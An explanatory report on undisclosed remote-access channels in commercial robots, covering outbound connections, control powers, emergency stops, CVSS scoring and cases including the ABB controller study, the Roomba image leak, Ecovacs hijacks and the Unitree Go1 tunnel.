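# Hidden remote access in commercial robots and who controls a deployed machine

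## How a robot is reached from outside and who can command it

Companies sell or lease commercial robots, from vacuum cleaners to four-legged inspection robots and humanoids, for use in homes, warehouses, hospitals, laboratories and public places. Many connect to the internet so that owners can run them from a phone and makers can repair and improve them after the sale. A remote access channel is any connection through which someone away from the robot can read its data, command it or change its software. Security researchers have found channels that owners did not know about or could not close. Who controls a robot in use depends on how each channel works and who holds the accounts and keys to it.

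### The connections of one robot

The G1 is a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. It has a depth camera, a laser scanner, four microphones, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, according to *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an overview from CIIRC CTU, a robotics institute at the Czech Technical University. Its external connections are unusually well documented because Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart and mapped them, along with its software, for *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*.

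Such a robot belongs to no network until it is provisioned, a first setup, often over Bluetooth, that gives it Wi-Fi details and an owner. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a security study of AI-driven robots, describes this step on the Go2, Unitree's robot dog. A phone finds the robot, completes a short handshake with it and sends the Wi-Fi details, and the robot reports whether it has joined the network. A much faster link then takes over, using WebRTC, a standard for exchanging live video and data between two devices. This link carries video and sensor data from the robot and motion commands to it. Mayoral-Vilches found both kinds of link on the G1. Bluetooth works only at short range, but it bypasses the building's network, so a firewall there can't block it.

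The owner mostly sees the phone app. On the G1, the app shows status, temperatures and alarms in real time and can calibrate the joints. If the phone is in another building, it and the robot first find each other through a cloud server. Video and commands then flow directly or through a relay, depending on the networks in between.

The G1's cloud services also include a message broker, a server that passes data and commands between many robots and the apps that control them. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (Kian, Ignatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system built around a broker. In it, a table-top robot called Blossom, which costs about $400, guided university students through therapy exercises, in some cases at home for six weeks. A web page on the student's laptop communicates with the robot through the broker, so neither needs the other's network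 address. The page publishes a command, such as a phrase to speak or a movement to make, under a topic reserved for that student's robot. The robot subscribes to the topic, carries out the command with its own motor software and publishes a reply that reports its status, completion or an error.

The G1 has separate programs for over-the-air updates, which are new software that the maker sends to the robot through a network. When Mayoral-Vilches recorded the start-up order, the robot launched network setup and the update programs before the software for walking and balance. One of the update programs then kept a connection open to an outside server.

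A robot's programs for balance, arms, speech and navigation exchange messages over an internal bus. The G1's bus works with a version of ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework, but support for that version ended in May 2023. Bridge programs connect the bus, which is not itself a remote channel, to the outside links, so a command that crosses the bridge can reach the software that moves the limbs.

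Other machines have two more channels. A tunnel is a connection opened from inside a private network that lets an outside party reach back in. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells tunnels as an ordinary maintenance product. Its *Amazon IoT secure tunneling* gives the example of a faulty temperature sensor in a factory a couple of hundred miles away. A technician opens a session to the sensor, finds a bad configuration file, resets the file and restarts the sensor without travelling. Some robots may also carry a cellular modem with its own SIM card. Their traffic then runs over a phone company's network instead of through the building's router, so the robot can stay online after its owner disconnects the Wi-Fi. Mayoral-Vilches's list of the G1's network interfaces includes Ethernet and Wi-Fi but no cellular modem.

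### Why a firewall does not stop them

A home router usually has one public internet address, which all the devices in the house share through network address translation. Each device also has a private address that works only inside the home network. When the robot contacts a server, the router replaces the robot's private address with the public one and records which device opened the connection and to where. When the server replies, the router uses that record to forward the reply to the robot. The router drops unsolicited messages from outside because they match no record. Campus networks may give devices public addresses instead, but their firewalls normally apply a similar rule, admitting only replies to connections opened from inside.

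A router that blocks unsolicited incoming traffic works well against someone who scans the internet for exposed machines, but it does little about a connection that the robot opens itself. The robot contacts its maker's server at start-up, then sends short messages periodically so that the router's table entry for the connection does not expire. Data can travel both ways along the open connection, so the server can send a command hours later and the router will treat it as a reply.

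Two recent systems work this way. In Kian and colleagues' design, the robot and the web page both connect outward to the broker, so the system ran on participants' home networks without any change to their firewalls. *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026) presents an industrial robot arm that an operator controls from a virtual-reality model of the workcell. The arm's controller accepts no incoming connections. It connects outward to a broker and receives the operator's commands over that connection. The broker accepts commands only from authenticated operator accounts. For both robots, then, who can give commands depends mainly on the broker's list of accounts and little on the firewall.

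Tunnels use the same opening. AWS's *Secure tunneling* describes a device behind a firewall that blocks every incoming connection. The broker delivers an access token to the device, and a remote login session then runs through the firewall. According to AWS's *What is secure tunneling?*, the traffic typically leaves by the port that browsers use for encrypted web pages. Few networks could close that port and remain useful. A network administrator can restrict outgoing traffic to a list of approved destinations, but household routers rarely come set up that way, and the list is hard to write if the robot's maker has not published which servers it connects to. Encryption also hides what the robot sends, although the administrator can still see that it is in contact with a server and how much data it sends.

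### Backdoor, vulnerability and telemetry

People use these three words loosely about robots, and often about the same connection.

The US standards institute NIST defines a backdoor in its *backdoor* glossary entry as "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system. That definition applies regardless of motive, although the same entry also records a narrower usage in which a backdoor is a malicious program that waits for commands. TechTarget's *backdoor (computing)* notes that developers create backdoors for troubleshooting and that attackers then use them. The most workable meaning for robots follows the first NIST definition. A backdoor is a working means of access that someone built in and did not disclose to the owner, whatever the reason.

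A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's designers did not intend to allow. NIST's *vulnerability* entry is broader and includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. Many backdoors are also vulnerabilities under that definition, but the distinction is still useful because a backdoor is built deliberately, while a vulnerability can be a mistake.

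Telemetry is data that a robot sends to its maker or another party about its own state or surroundings. The *Glossary* of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes telemetry, which devices may send more or less continually, from diagnostic data, which they send on particular occasions such as a crash. Telemetry gives nobody control of the robot. Makers can also collect it openly. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* documents a service on Spot, the US company's four-legged robot, that gathers operating metrics to help the company improve the product. Complaints about telemetry usually concern data that the owner did not know about or had not agreed to send.

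One channel can fall under several of these headings. Suppose a company makes delivery robots for hospitals and installs tunnel software on each one so that its engineers can correct a faulty map without a site visit. To the engineers this is a support tool, much like the one AWS sells. The manual does not mention it, so the hospital's IT department has never assessed it, and to the hospital it is a backdoor. Every robot in the fleet (all the robots that depend on the same servers or credentials) accepts the same password for the tunnel, so a former contractor who still has it can log in to any of them. The shared password is a vulnerability, and would be even if the manual had described the tunnel in full. Nobody intended to spy on the hospital. CIIRC CTU mentions a reported remote-control backdoor in a real robot, Unitree's older Go1 robot dog.

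### Four powers and who may hold them

A person with access to a robot may be able to watch through it, command it, update it or stop it. A well-designed system grants these powers separately.

A program that has logged in to Spot can request camera images, a map of nearby obstacles or the state of each joint. To move the robot, it must also synchronise clocks with it, acquire a lease (in effect, a right of control), keep a software stop from triggering and switch on motor power before sending movement commands. Kian and colleagues also restrict access, in their case at the broker. Each of their robots has its own credentials, which cover only the topics it needs and which the research team can revoke. If a maker instead lets one credential open many topics, someone who gains access to one robot can reach the rest of the fleet.

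The power to update a robot deserves the most caution, because software sets the rules about who may watch or command it, and whoever can replace that software can change the rules. A robot's behaviour can also change without any new software on the robot. Kian and colleagues could revise the therapy exercises during their study by editing the hosted web application, and participants would not have seen an update. For some activities, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o generated dialogue that the robot could then speak aloud.

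| Who | Watch | Command | Update | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whatever the app or programming interface exposes | Through an account or controller that the robot accepts | May be able to accept or delay an update, rarely to inspect it | App, power switch, removal of the battery |
| On-site operator | The controller's display, and plain sight | Within the rights that the owner or maker grants | Usually none | Button on the machine, if it has one within reach |
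| Maker | Any data that the robot sends to its servers | Wherever its servers relay commands, including teleoperation (direct control by a person at a distance) | Yes, if the robot accepts its updates remotely | Stop command, or an end to the service |
| Cloud supplier | Technically possible where its systems handle readable data | Technically possible through a broker that it runs | Possible if it hosts the updates and the robot does not check that they come from the maker | Can cut off the service; the robot may or may not halt |
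| Intruder | Whatever the stolen account or credential can read | Whatever the stolen account or credential can command | Only if the robot accepts the intruder's software | Can send a stop, or block the owner's |
| State that can compel the maker | Data that the maker holds or can collect | Through the maker | Through the maker | By an order to disable robots or end the service |

Evidence that these capabilities exist does not show that anyone has used them. The cloud supplier's row is mostly theoretical. Kian and colleagues ran their broker, databases and recordings on AWS, with encrypted storage and access limited to study staff, and a supplier that read its customers' messages would risk its business. Still, a buyer who asks only about the maker will overlook the company whose computers the whole system runs on. The state's row describes no separate channel. A government with legal authority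 over the maker can gain at most the maker's own capabilities, so a maker that cannot read a robot's camera has no footage to hand over.

Owners have less control over a robot than the word "owner" suggests, because most of their powers depend on an account on someone else's server and would be lost with that account. Other people have even less control. The ICO points out that the user of a connected product need not be its owner, and a hospital patient or a visitor to the laboratory may appear on a robot's cameras without having an account.

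### A stop button and a stop command

A button on the machine and a stop command sent over a network can both halt a robot, but they fail in different ways. Spot has a button at the rear of its body that cuts power to the motors, according to *E-Stop*, a guide from DroneDeploy, whose software works with the robot. Pressing it requires no account, working network or cooperation from the maker. The motors cannot power up while any of Spot's emergency stops is active, so a remote operator cannot simply overrule the person who pressed the button. However, the button only helps if someone is beside the robot and willing to reach for it while it moves.

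A stop command cannot reach a robot if the network is down or an intruder has locked the owner out of the account. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a software stop that addresses this by requiring one or more designated programs to keep checking in with the robot. Each check-in answers a small challenge from the robot, which confirms that the program is live. If the check-ins cease for longer than a set timeout, the robot cuts motor power, even if no stop command reaches it.

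How much protection this gives depends on the settings. The documentation permits a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours, and from version 3.3 of the software onward, Spot can also run without the check-in service. Stopping is not always safe either. An abrupt loss of motor power makes Spot drop to the ground, and a humanoid would fall from a greater height. The company therefore recommends a gentler setting for Spot, in which the robot sits down first. Changing the stop configuration while the motors are running also cuts power abruptly, so someone who can only stop the robot could still damage it or hurt a person beside it.

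Some makers use a physical switch to limit what software can do to a robot. On the wheeled robot that Husarion's *EMU Configuration* covers, software commands can change the robot's physical state only when a hardware switch is set to allow it. The motors also stop immediately if internal communication fails. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has separate requirements for emergency stops and for the failure of a power supply or communication network.

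### What a CVE number and a CVSS score tell

A CVE number identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that everyone who discusses it means the same flaw. Organisations that partner with the CVE Program assign the numbers and publish the records, according to the program's *About CVE*. A Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score rates the technical severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Under the current versions, 9.0 or more is critical.

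A CVSS score does not measure intent, so a test login that an engineer forgot to remove scores the same as one that somebody planted, if both give the same access. It also does not measure the danger in a particular place. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", and the database's staff score only the innate features of a flaw, so the same flaw gets the same score whether the robot is in a locked laboratory or a nursery. A very high score can also reflect missing information, because the staff assume the worst and assign a 10 when a maker announces a vulnerability without giving details.

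Since April 15, 2026, the database has analysed only the CVEs that meet its priority criteria, and it no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitting organisation has supplied one (NIST, 2026). The only score for some robot flaws may therefore come from the organisation that reported them, which can be the maker. NIST made the change because of the volume of new CVEs. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* reported more than 67,000 by September 18 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, with AI tools speeding up discovery (Mascellino, 2026). The count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). Even with this many CVEs, the absence of one for a given robot is weak evidence that it is secure, because researchers may never have examined it.

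## What was known before 2025

Early research on robot security borrowed its methods from ordinary computing. Researchers looked for a programming or configuration error, reported it to the maker and published once a patch was ready or a deadline had passed. They generally assumed that the danger came from an outsider exploiting a mistake. That assumption fitted several pre-2025 cases badly, because the maker had built in the access on purpose or was itself collecting the data.

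### A factory robot under an intruder's control

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2017) showed that an intruder could take complete control of a widely used factory robot over a network. The robot tested was the IRB 140, a six-axis arm from the engineering company ABB that carries up to 6 kg and works inside a cage. It cost about $75,000 with its controller, cage and installation.

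The controller is a cabinet containing several computers. One plans the movements and another drives the motors, while the operator uses a teach pendant, a handheld tablet with a joystick. These parts accepted new software from each other without checking that it came from ABB, so an intruder who controlled the main computer could also replace the software on the pendant.

A robot arm constantly compares the actual angle of each joint with the intended one and corrects the difference. The team started by halving the setting that controls how strongly the first joint corrects. When they programmed the arm to move in a straight line, its path shifted by less than 2 mm. An operator might well miss an error that small, but it can be enough to ruin a machined part, and a slightly altered weld could weaken a car body.

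In the next experiment, the team altered the pendant so that its screen showed manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. A technician who trusted the screen might walk up to the arm. The emergency stop on this model is wired to a safety board that users cannot reprogram, so someone who noticed the danger in time could still halt the robot. On ABB's YuMi, which works beside people without a cage, software alone switches between manual and automatic mode. Quarta and colleagues had no YuMi to test, but its code suggested that an intruder could switch modes without the operator doing anything.

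They also prepared settings meant to push the joints past their physical limits, but never ran them because doing so might have wrecked the robot. A technician who normally operated the arm looked at the files and confirmed that the settings would be destructive, so this part of the evidence is one expert's judgement.

Researchers later disabled a safety stop on another machine. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021), a survey of the field, describes an industrial transport robot whose laser scanners feed a safety computer, which cuts motor power when an obstacle comes too close. Default passwords and an undivided internal network let the researchers change that computer's program. The robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The maker acknowledged the flaw and has since fixed it.

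### How exposed the factories were

Quarta and colleagues spent about two weeks using two public search engines for internet-connected devices to look for robots that outsiders could reach. They counted 28 exposed robots from five manufacturers, although the five ABB entries seem to represent only three distinct controllers. One of those three had its login system switched off. The team did not try to connect to the robots. A search for one brand of industrial router, which robot makers resell for remote maintenance, returned 1,044 devices, though many may not have been connected to a robot.

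The maintenance connection is the part of the study closest to later disputes. ABB offered a "service box" that let it monitor a robot remotely, including over a mobile phone network. The box exchanged data with the controller through an account whose password ABB had built into the software and owners could not change. Quarta and colleagues classed this as weak authentication. The account was also a backdoor if ABB had not told owners about it. The team also warned that a badly configured mobile connection could let all the factories using one vendor's robots reach each other's machines.

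ABB confirmed the flaws, patched or mitigated all of them and issued an advisory before the paper came out. The router's maker also fixed a flaw the team had found. The controller stored users' passwords in an easily reversible form, but ABB defended this as "by design" because the login system existed mainly to assign roles and prevent mistakes.

A patch protects a robot only after the factory installs it, and factories have good reasons to wait. An update can stop production or introduce new faults, and Quarta and colleagues cite an executive at the robot maker Fanuc who estimated that unplanned downtime costs up to $20,000 a minute. Robots also stay in service much longer than office computers. In a follow-up, *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, the researchers called such machines legacy systems, which owners can't promptly replace and which were designed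 on the assumption that the surrounding network is trustworthy. ABB's patches are therefore weak evidence that robots already in use were protected.

Quarta and colleagues sent a survey to 50 robotics experts in universities and industry, and 20 answered. About 30% had robots accessible from the internet, 76% had never done a professional security assessment, and more than half did not consider a cyberattack realistic. The team acknowledged that the sample was too small for statistically significant results.

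### Why makers published and fixed so little

*Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan et al., December 2019) presented a public catalogue of flaws in robots and their components. Most of the team worked for Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot-security company that sponsored the database and had a commercial interest in the subject. Mayoral Vilches later took apart the Unitree G1.

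A search of the CVE list for "robot" returned 43 entries at the time. The new database started with 110 vulnerabilities. ABB accounted for 61, more than all the other listed makers together, while Fanuc had six and Universal Robots, which makes arms that work beside people, had five. These counts, like CVE numbers, are a poor guide to which robots were safest. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues thought it highly likely that companies kept quiet about minor flaws. Published flaws were not always fixed either. For one ABB flaw, the mitigation was a warning to users, with no change to the product.

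Mayoral Vilches and colleagues believed that most robot makers completely ignored security flaws. They described companies as embarrassed by flaws, under pressure from clients or unable to deal with security researchers. Engineers also have to reproduce a flaw before fixing it, which on a robot can require the same combination of hardware, components and software versions. Existing CVE entries often left those details out. Contributors to their vulnerability database were asked to supply them. The database's policy was to publish a new flaw 90 days after first contacting the maker, whether or not a fix was ready. Google's security researchers already used a similar deadline to put pressure on software companies.

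Some makers did not accept that there was anything to fix. *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) presented a prototype that locked and encrypted a Universal Robots arm, leaving it useless to its owner. When the researchers raised the matter in person, company representatives replied that the robot "is designed to be open". Customers do need to run their own programs on these arms, but Quarta and colleagues had already pointed out that such programs can run without access to the underlying operating system.

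The dispute also exposed a limit in how researchers had framed robot security. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues defined a vulnerability as "a mistake in software or hardware" that a malicious person can use to gain access. Quarta and colleagues considered attackers ranging from a dishonest technician to a nation state, but not the robot's own maker. Neither approach clearly covered a remote-access channel that a company had built deliberately and that worked as intended. The database's own severity score gave more weight than CVSS to physical safety and less to data loss. That suited factories better than homes, where the best-known cases of the next few years involved cameras and microphones.

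*Clustering and Analysis of Vulnerabilities Present in Different Robot Types* (2020) used text analysis on the database's entries to look for patterns in the severity of different kinds of flaw.

### Pictures from test homes

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review revealed that pictures taken by Roomba robot vacuums had ended up on social media. One showed a woman on the toilet and another showed a child. Test versions of the J7 series, made by the US company iRobot, had taken the pictures in 2020. The magazine obtained 15 of the about two million images that iRobot had shared with the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022).

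Images from robot vacuums leaked online without anyone hacking a robot. A vacuum that avoids shoes and pet waste relies on software trained on many pictures in which a person has marked the objects. Eileen Guo, who led the investigation into the leak, traced the images' route in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023). The robots sent them from testers' homes to iRobot's servers, and iRobot passed them to Scale AI, whose gig workers in Venezuela labelled them. Some workers posted pictures in private Facebook and Discord groups to ask colleagues for help with unfamiliar objects. One picture, of a woman, came with a note that labellers should not tag it because it was there only for context.

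iRobot confirmed that the images were genuine. It said that they came from paid data collectors and employees who had agreed to the recording, and that the robots carried modifications absent from the models on sale, as well as a sticker announcing that video was in progress. It also said that its retail J-series robots immediately delete any image in which they detect a person. The company informed the people in the 15 images and ended its contract with Scale AI. It did not answer Guo's questions about what else it was doing to prevent another leak.

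The consent was narrower than iRobot's reply suggested. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reported that nearly a dozen testers contacted the magazine after its first article. Many had known that the robot would record them but had not expected strangers at another company to look at the pictures. iRobot's *Global Test Agreement for Development Robots* (2019) allowed the company to review the video, use it for machine learning and share it with outside service providers, but did not mention labelling by people. It also left testers to move anyone they did not want recorded out of view, although children and visitors in the house had not signed the agreement.

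The testers who complained may not have been typical. One tester with a background in IT security thought iRobot had disclosed the data collection responsibly, but he still objected to controls so loose that a contractor could export the images.

A conventional security test would probably have missed the problem. In 2022, the non-profit Mozilla hired an outside firm to examine another model, the Roomba i3, and the firm found "no issues of any kind", according to Mozilla's *iRobot Roombas*. Such a test can show whether a stranger can break into the vacuum, but not what a contractor's workers do with pictures the maker has handed over.

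The company responsible for that data has since changed owners. iRobot (2026) announced on January 23, 2026 that it had emerged from bankruptcy under the full ownership of Shenzhen-based Picea Robotics and an affiliated company. It set up a US subsidiary, iRobot Safe, for data protection and governance. Households that bought a Roomba because they trusted the company under its previous ownership now depend on these new arrangements.

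### Ecovacs, from outside and inside

The Chinese company Ecovacs faced complaints in 2024 about strangers' access to its robots and about the company's own access. Dennis Giese, a researcher who had studied robot vacuums for years, gave the first warning. He found a way to take over Ecovacs vacuums and lawnmowers through Bluetooth and reach their cameras and microphones. Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you* reported that Giese told Ecovacs about the flaw in December 2023, but the company had still not fixed it in October 2024, when Australia's ABC News used it to break into a vacuum with the owner's permission. *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners* (Paganini, 2024) reported that Giese and a fellow researcher, Braelynn, had presented their findings at the Def Con hacking conference that August, and that Ecovacs had promised fixes.

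By then, intruders had already taken control of robot vacuums in people's homes. In May 2024 Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard snatches of a voice from his Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum. The app showed that someone outside his household was using the live camera feed and the remote control, according to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024). He restarted the robot, but the voice returned, shouting racial slurs, so he switched it off and moved it to the garage. On the same day another X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while strangers shouted through its speaker, and five days later a third owner, in El Paso, had a similar experience. ABC News could not establish how many robots the intruders had accessed, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*.

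Ecovacs told ABC that it had detected a "credential-stuffing event" from a single internet address, Digital Trends reported. In credential stuffing, an attacker takes usernames and passwords stolen from other services and tries them in bulk, so it works on people who reuse passwords. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because PC Gamer reported that the abuse continued after Swenson changed his password. A login session that stayed open or a separate flaw could account for this. There is no good evidence that the intruders used Giese's Bluetooth method, which works only near the robot. If Ecovacs is right, they got in one account at a time, whereas the vacuum cases of 2026 involved access to whole fleets through makers' servers.

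In the same month as the ABC break-in, Australian journalists reported that Deebot vacuums were sending photos and audio to Ecovacs itself to train its AI, according to Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024). The privacy policy in the app allowed the company to collect maps of the home, voice recordings, photos and videos for research. It also allowed Ecovacs to keep and use recordings that owners had deleted through the app. Because this collection did not depend on a security flaw, fixing the Bluetooth link or choosing a stronger password would not have stopped it.

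## The remote tunnel in the Unitree Go1, 2021 to 2025

Ecovacs had described its data collection in a privacy policy, but Unitree Robotics did not mention in the documentation for its Go1 robot dog that a built-in tunnel connected the robot to an outside service whenever it was online. In March 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, published a report on the tunnel, which they called a backdoor. Unitree replied that the tunnel was a vulnerability in a feature meant for customers.

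### A tunnel that started with the robot

Unitree launched the Go1 in 2021 in three versions, priced at $2,700, $3,500 and $8,500, according to IEEE Spectrum. The robot weighs 12 kg, and Unitree advertised it to consumers as a companion. The most expensive version, the Edu, was for research institutions. The US Marine Corps armed a Go1 for a trial in 2023, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*.

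Unitree installed the same tunnel software on all three versions, according to CyberInsider. The software was a client for CloudSail, a remote access service from the Chinese company Zhexi Technology. CloudSail's customers mainly use it to control industrial equipment and other connected devices, much as they might use AWS's tunnels.

The client ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer inside the robot, and launched every time the robot started. Unitree's *Go1 Edu*, a support document for developers, identifies the Pi as the motion control board, so the tunnel led to the same computer that ran the walking software. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that if a particular setting was on, the robot contacted Unitree's website and then connected to CloudSail. Ordinary routers allow such outgoing connections, and CloudSail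 could then link the robot directly to a computer elsewhere.

Unitree did not ask owners to opt in or give them a way to opt out, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the hacker group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!). SecurityWeek also reported that the robot's software contained remnants of an older, inactive tunnel client. So CloudSail was probably not Unitree's first attempt to build remote access into the Go1.

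### What a holder of the key could do

CloudSail's customers manage their devices with a key, a secret string that gives a program access to the service. One key covered the whole Go1 fleet. Anyone who had it could list the connected robots with their internet addresses and open a tunnel to any robot that was online. The tunnel led to the robot's web interface, which required no login, so someone with the key needed nothing else to watch live pictures from the robot's cameras.

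Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) explained that an intruder could take full control of the robot by also logging in to its Raspberry Pi, if the owner had not changed the factory username and password. Few owners are likely to have changed them, because some of the robot's own scripts rely on the factory password, and heise online warned that the Go1 does not work properly without it. Once logged in, an intruder could install software on the computer that moves the legs, and could command, update or stop the robot as well as watch through its cameras.

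AHA! pointed out that an intruder on a Go1 also has the robot's access to the local network. In a university laboratory, that could include file servers and other researchers' computers, which a firewall at the edge of the network does not protect from devices inside it.

An outsider needed a valid key to use the tunnel, so Axios overstated the case when it wrote that the tunnel allowed "anyone" to spy on customers. Unitree did not need to break in, and CloudSail's operator, which issued and checked the key, may not have needed to either.

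### The 1,919 robots

Makris and Finisterre found the tunnel while experimenting with their own Go1s. They analysed the robot's software, obtained a working key and used it to look up which robots had connected to CloudSail. SecurityWeek reported that 1,919 had connected at some point, although only two were still active. Most of the connections came from Chinese internet addresses. Others came from academic and corporate networks abroad, including those of MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo, and a few robots had connected through the satellite service Starlink, according to CyberInsider.

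These figures show that the client worked on customers' robots around the world, and that it got through the defences of well-run networks whose administrators had probably never heard of it. They do not show how many Go1s Unitree sold or how many an intruder could have reached on any one day. The list may also make universities look more prominent among Go1 users than they were. They often own blocks of internet addresses that anyone can trace to them, while a robot in a home appears under the name of the internet provider.

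A robot got onto the list because its client had contacted CloudSail, whether or not anyone ever opened a tunnel to it, so the count is not evidence of misuse either. Axios reported only that the universities' robots "could have been vulnerable at some point". The researchers tested the access on each other's robots and confirmed that it worked. The two active robots on the list may have been their own.

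Official records contain no sign of attacks using the flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed it on March 28, 2025, and the assessment appears in the CVE catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025). CISA noted a proof of concept, meaning that someone had demonstrated an attack but there was no evidence of a real one. It also judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack, but that a successful one would give them total control. OpenCVE's tracking page, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), shows that the flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities with known attacks and lists the estimated probability of exploitation as below 1%.

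This is limited reassurance, because an intruder with a valid key would have used CloudSail exactly as an authorised technician does, and the robot's owner would have had little reason to notice. Much of the evidence would be in the service's records, if anyone kept them. The estimate of under 1% is also a forecast, so it doesn't cover the years before Unitree cancelled the key.

There is good evidence that strangers could have used the tunnel to watch and control Go1s, but no public evidence so far that anyone did so to harm an owner. One document, Unitree's statement on the case, does describe break-ins to customers' robots if read literally. In the statement, printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company accuses hackers of using the key to change data and programs on "the user's machine" and of compromising customers' privacy.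 But Unitree identifies no victims, gives no dates, and was responding to the researchers' publication, so it was most likely describing their demonstration.

### From a public warning to a CVE number

The first warning came more than 15 months before the report.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2021 | Unitree launches the tunnel service | TechBullion |
| December 2, 2023 | The researchers warn Unitree on Twitter of a suspected backdoor | AHA! |
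| March 21, 2025 | They publish their findings on Twitter, GitHub and LinkedIn | AHA! |
| March 22, 2025 | They email Unitree | AHA! |
| March 23, 2025 | Unitree "silently" fixes the problem | AHA! |
| March 24, 2025 | Unitree changes the management key | TechBullion |
| March 27, 2025 | AHA! hosts a demonstration and publishes CVE-2025-2894 | AHA! |
| March 29, 2025 | Unitree shuts down the tunnel service | TechBullion |
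| April 1, 2025 | Axios reports Unitree's public statement | Axios |

Makris and Finisterre published their findings a day before they emailed Unitree, whereas researchers usually notify the maker first. In their favour, they had raised the matter publicly in December 2023, so the 90-day deadline that some researchers give makers had passed several times over. But that first message was a tweet about a suspicion they had not yet confirmed, which was easier to miss or dismiss than a technical report. Makris later told IEEE Spectrum, in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), that the pair had had "some bad experiences" communicating with Unitree. Whatever the company knew in 2023, it acted within days once the details were public.

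AHA! dates the fix to March 23 and explains elsewhere in its advisory that Unitree invalidated the key. Unitree says it changed the key on March 24. The two dates probably refer to the same event, since an evening in the United States is already the next day in China. Unitree's shutdown on March 29, after the CVE entry had appeared, was a separate and more thorough step. All of these steps took place on the service's side and changed nothing on the robots, so none of them was a patch in the ordinary sense.

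The CVE entry lists one affected version of the Go1's software, whose version number includes the date May 11, 2022. According to Unitree, the tunnel service was already seven months old by then, so earlier versions may also have contained the client.

The severity scores also conflict. AHA!'s advisory gives a tentative CVSS score of 6.1, while the CVE entry, which AHA! also supplied, gives 6.6. Both scores are based on identical ratings of the flaw's features, so at most one can be right. For a flaw of this type, CVSS adds a figure for impact to a figure for how easy the flaw is to exploit, then rounds the total up to one decimal place. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a Croatian database entry, lists the two figures as 5.9 and 0.7, which add up to 6.6, so the 6.1 looks like an error in the draft. Both scores count as medium, although Axios called the vulnerability critical.

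The flaw gives complete control of a robot but has only a medium score because AHA! assumed that an attacker would already need high privileges, in this case the key. This lowered the exploitability figure. The impact figure is close to its maximum, since AHA! rated the potential damage as high in every category. Under the same formula, an otherwise identical flaw that required no privileges would score 8.1. The assumption makes sense for a stranger, who first has to get the key, but much less sense for the companies that already had it. A CVSS score cannot reflect an owner's concern about those companies.

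### Unitree's reply

Unitree argued that a backdoor differs from a vulnerability in "concealment and intent", and that the tunnel involved neither. NIST's definition of a backdoor does not include motive, so the tunnel could still be a backdoor even if Unitree is right about intent. Both labels can also apply, with the undisclosed tunnel as the backdoor and the leaked key as the vulnerability.

AHA! classified the case as CWE-912, or hidden functionality. In CWE, a standard catalogue of types of software weakness, this category covers functions that are undocumented and that users would not easily find. The classification supports the researchers' claim that the function was concealed, but it does not cover intent. NIST's *CVE-2025-2894 Detail* repeats the classification and the phrase "undocumented backdoor", but it adds little independent support because it credits the classification to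 AHA!, which was helping the researchers to publish.

On concealment, Unitree said that anyone could log in to the robot with the default username and password and see all its files, including the tunnel client. This is largely true. The company's own support document tells Edu developers to log in this way, and AHA!'s advisory shows the client among the programs that run at start-up, so an engineer who looked for it could have found it. But an owner could not tell from the presence of a file that the program connects to an outside company or that someone else holds a key to it. A family that bought the cheapest Go1 and ran it from a phone had no reason to look. The default login is also poor practice. In July 2025 another CVE entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-45466* (2025), listed the storage of login details in plain text in the Go1's software as a separate flaw.

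Unitree also pointed to a service agreement whose Article 2.5 described risks to stability and security. The agreement was on the tunnel service's website, not with the robot. CyberInsider described the site as defunct, written in Chinese and hinting at plans for a commercial remote-control service. After the article appeared, a reader commented that the site was working again, that its terms seemed to describe an experimental service and that a payment page followed. This thin evidence is consistent with Unitree's claim that it built the tunnel for customers, but it does not show that customers agreed to it. Such terms inform people who sign up for the service, but the Go1 connected to CloudSail even if its owner had never visited the site.

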